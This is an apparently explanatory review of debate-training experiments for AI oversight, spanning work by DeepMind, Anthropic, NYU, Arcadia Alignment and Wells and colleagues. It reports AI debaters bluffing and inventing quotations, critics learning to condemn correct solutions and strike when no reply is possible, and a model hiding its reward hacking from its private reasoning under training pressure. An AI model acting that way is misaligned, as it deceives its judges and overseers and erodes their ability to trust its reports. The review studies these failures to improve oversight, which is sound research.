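To prevent collusion, the team proposes starting debate training before the model is misaligned enough to collude, so that the reward discourages each small step towards collusion. The team is more cautious about using debate only after training, to monitor a model that may already be misaligned. It recommends training models to debate first, then sometimes running the full debate while they are in use to catch bad behaviour. This approach depends on the starting model being as harmless as the team assumes, which the experiment did not test.

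Using one model for both roles creates another risk. The developer discards Bob's critiques, but the model keeps what it learned from writing them. The network that solves problems as Alice has also been rewarded, as Bob, for bluffing and, with the weakened judge, for inventing quotations. The team's own case for debate is that bad habits rewarded in one situation may spread to others, and Bob's habits are not obviously an exception. Separate networks would reduce this risk but take up twice as much memory. The researchers list the effects of debate training on deception, sycophancy and scheming as future work.

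### Debate and released Gemini models

The experiment used models from the Gemini 2.5 generation. The team presents the result as an encouraging early step in ongoing research. Neither the paper nor the post describes using debate to train a released model.

Two months later, Google published its safety documents for a much newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The contents pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list sections on model training, safeguards during use, AI control, and an alignment assessment that covers specification gaming and cheating. Neither debate nor amplified oversight appears in those headings, but a heading such as "Model Training" could cover many methods, so Google may still have used debate. The section on AI control shows that it has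 become part of how Google presents the safety of a released model, as Shah had expected.

One finding in the Argon report is directly relevant to debate design. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage about a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's private reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in what it wrote. The share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the private reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

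Neither Bob nor the judge could see Alice's private reasoning, so she had no direct incentive to disguise it. This protects evidence that developers may want when they audit the finished model, but it also deprives Bob of information that Irving had wanted the opponent to have in prover-estimator debate. If Bob could quote her private reasoning against her, he would catch more deliberate deception at first, but Alice would then be rewarded for learning to keep her plans out of it.

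## Debate training by other groups

Anthropic trained models to debate before DeepMind did. In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained versions of the company's Claude 2 model to argue about QuALITY reading-test stories that the judge could not see. Models in the company's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater now wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's. Its reward was how much more strongly the judge favoured its answer over the other one.

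The judge was also trained, which required the correct answers to the training questions. On 500 new questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which saw the questions but no arguments, stayed at about 67% despite similar training. The main judge's accuracy was averaged over the same set of debaters at each stage, so the gain came from a better judge. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on its accuracy, which Radhakrishnan attributed to the limits of the available models.

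### Trained debaters and a fixed judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a year later, again using stories, that debate training made the judge more accurate, the effect missing from the earlier work. The debater was a much smaller model, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, stayed fixed during the debater's training. Arnesen and colleagues had first adapted the judge to human verdicts from earlier experiments, because the unmodified model sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

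During training, the debater wrote two versions of a speech and the software played out the debate from each. Let r₀ and r₁ be the judge's average final confidence in the debater's side after each version. The debater then learned to prefer the first version with probability

e^(7r₀) / (e^(7r₀) + e^(7r₁))

If the judge ends up 70% confident after one version and 50% after the other, the target is about 80%. Standard direct preference optimization records only which version did better, not by how much.

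The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% before this stage of training. When it debated a copy of itself, the judge was four percentage points more accurate than before. Training a consultant also raised the share of cases in which the judge believed it from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

With training, debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated the first. The researchers also tested both with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

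There was little sign that refutation helped. Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases with the two separate consultants described earlier. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, as after two-turn debates. It seems to have benefited mostly from seeing evidence for both answers. An eight-billion-parameter model may also have been too weak to refute arguments.

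In both experiments, the debaters argued for assigned sides, so half of the arguments defended a wrong answer. The experiments could show whether training helps a judge, but not whether it teaches a model to give better answers itself, which is what a developer wants from debate training.

### Judges who could not program

In 2024 a team at NYU tried to replace the hidden story with a real gap in expertise. Five judges with no programming experience saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the right output. The team prompted the arguing models but did not train them. With GPT-4-Turbo and easy functions, judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. With Claude 3 Opus and harder functions, they were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies.

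Both wrong debate verdicts in the first round concerned a function that seems to write the number 8 in base 3, which would give 22. The code subtracts 3 at each step instead of dividing by 3, so it returns 222. A good honest debater should be able to point out a detail like this to a beginner.

The consultants were the bigger problem, because their lies were so unconvincing. One had to argue that the text "Hello world" contained a sentence starting with the word "I", and appealed to the function's "abstract" logic. Claude refused to take part if its instructions hinted at deception. Harder functions made the lies less obvious, but they also led the honest debaters to make mistakes. The team dropped the project and did not count it as a negative result for debate, since an experiment on oversight needs a liar who can fool an unaided judge. That seems fair, and twenty debates were too few to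 settle much.

### Selection in place of training

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to study debate training without running it. For each problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results by giving a probability that the solution was correct. As a substitute for training, the researchers picked the drafts that did best with this judge. This cost about $500 a problem, but it let them vary the pressure on each player separately.

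Suppose the proposer draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, allowing repeats, and keeps the one the judge likes most. If k is a solution's rank in the pool, with N for the judge's favourite, the chance of ending up with that solution is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the favourite is selected 18% of the time instead of 2%. Selection for the critic works the same way, but favours the critiques that most lower the judge's opinion of the solution. The researchers then checked how often the final solution was correct.

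They used 28 problems in competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, choosing ones that Sonnet solved at most 60% of the time. Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, where the judge increasingly approved wrong programs. Adding a critic reversed that decline. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate raised accuracy more than having Sonnet spend a similar number of extra tokens on its solution, but on Lean the extra tokens worked better.

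However, choosing the most damaging critiques helped almost no more than using ordinary ones. The estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit, and selection did seem to help on about half of the programming problems, because the selected critiques more often included an input on which the program failed.

One of these critiques led to the right verdict despite a miscalculation. The problem asks how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a network, and the critic tested the proposed formula on a centre with two neighbours. It said that the right answer was 4 and the formula gave 6, and the judge rejected the solution outright. The right answer is actually 5, since the first step reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes 4 more on average, but the formula was still wrong. A less successful critique had tried the same case, wrongly arrived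 at 6, and concluded that the formula passed.

A follow-up analysis compared two ways to use extra critiques: averaging the judge's scores over all of them, or keeping only the most damaging one. Averaging accounted for most of the improvement, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's preliminary finding that a ready-made critic worked no better than no critic, and that the critic had to train alongside the solver. The most likely explanation is a difference in optimisation pressure. Selecting the best of 20 drafts can find only tricks that Sonnet already produces occasionally, and nothing carries over from one problem to the next. A model in training can learn a trick on one problem and use it on all the others, as DeepMind's Alice did with imaginary reviews. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that optimising the critic may matter only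 once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

### Better solutions and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues ran an experiment similar to DeepMind's, except that they trained their debaters. The debaters were copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, and the judge was Meta's much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. In the short version, a proposer wrote a solution and a critic attacked it. In the long version, the proposer could then reply, and the critic responded once more. For comparison, the researchers also trained the proposer without a critic and with the answer key.

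With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. Both versions of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the answer key. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the methods gave similar results. That judge already recognised correct solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so the critic could add little. Elasky and colleagues found the same limit with untrained models.

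Meanwhile, the accuracy of the Llama judge's verdicts fell sharply after about 50 of the 100 training steps in the long version, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In the long version, it often began by agreeing that the solution looked right, then declared it incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The Qwen judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

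The solutions kept improving even though the judge rejected so many good ones, because the proposer made eight attempts at each problem and the software compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. Most attempts are rejected, but correct ones still do better than average, so the proposer learns to produce more of them. Learning stops only when the judge accepts correct and incorrect solutions at the same rate, which is roughly what happened when DeepMind put no limit on the length of its critic's output.

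Wells and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison with training without a critic. They ran each design once and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for training without a critic. They also had no runs with a critic that did not learn.

They attribute the judge's decline to the rules of the game. The critic gains whenever it persuades the judge that a solution is wrong, even if the solution is correct, and it always speaks last. They expect the same behaviour from other models on other tasks. Possible remedies include a heavy penalty for objections that the proposer can show are baseless, and final statements that both sides write at the same time.

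A panel of judges might also be harder to fool than a single one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested several kinds of panel with untrained debaters, and none significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, regardless of the number of judges. It did not test panels against a critic trained to exploit them.

### Why DeepMind saw less reward hacking

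| | Wells and colleagues | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | MATH, mostly solved at the start | Harder competition problems, about two thirds solved at the start |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, far weaker than the debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, about level with the debaters at first |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | As long as the critic wanted |
| Critique | At most 768 tokens, or about 575 words | At most 50, 100 or 150 words |
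| Last word | Critic | Critic, or solver in the longer version |

The findings disagree partly because they use different baselines. DeepMind found less reward hacking than in training without a critic, while Wells and colleagues found more than at the start of their own run, so both findings could be true of the same experiment.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, DeepMind's researchers argue that Qwen3-30B had largely mastered the MATH problems before training began, both as solver and as critic. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially by limiting the length of its reasoning. Wells and colleagues do not describe the limit that way and discuss the number of tokens mainly as a cost.

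DeepMind's view has a plausible mechanism. When nearly all solutions are correct, a critic can win only by inventing faults, so it practises inventing them. A critic with little room to think will also struggle to find the real faults that remain. Arcadia Alignment ran into this second problem when it switched off Sonnet's private reasoning. Its critics would raise and withdraw several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which gave the judge good reason to doubt the critics.

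But easy problems and short reasoning cannot fully explain why the critic took over. DeepMind's task was hard and its critic could reason at length, yet the critic still took over without a limit on the length of its critiques. The word limit therefore looks like the most important difference. Even DeepMind's highest limit allowed only about a quarter of what the critic could write in the other experiment.

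The judge's strength probably mattered too, since the weaker judge deteriorated faster in both experiments. Who spoke last may also have mattered. DeepMind's weakened judge held up better when the solver could answer the critic, whereas the longer debate in the other experiment ended with an attack.

The way the two experiments assigned sides cannot explain the difference, because both rewarded the critic only for attacking and neither forced the solver to defend a wrong answer, which the 2023 and 2024 designs did.

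A fairly small experiment could test whether the choice of task, as DeepMind argues, or the word limit explains the judge's reliability. It would use the same debaters and judge to train on easy and hard problems, each with and without a 150-word limit on critiques. Runs without a critic would give a baseline rate of hacking. If the judge stayed reliable on easy problems once critiques were short, the word limit would be the main cause. If it stayed reliable on hard problems even with long critiques, DeepMind would be right about the choice of task, and its own trouble with an unlimited critic would need another explanation. Wells and colleagues estimate that one run costs about $250, so four designs with three runs each would cost around $3,000, or more if the hard problems needed longer reasoning.
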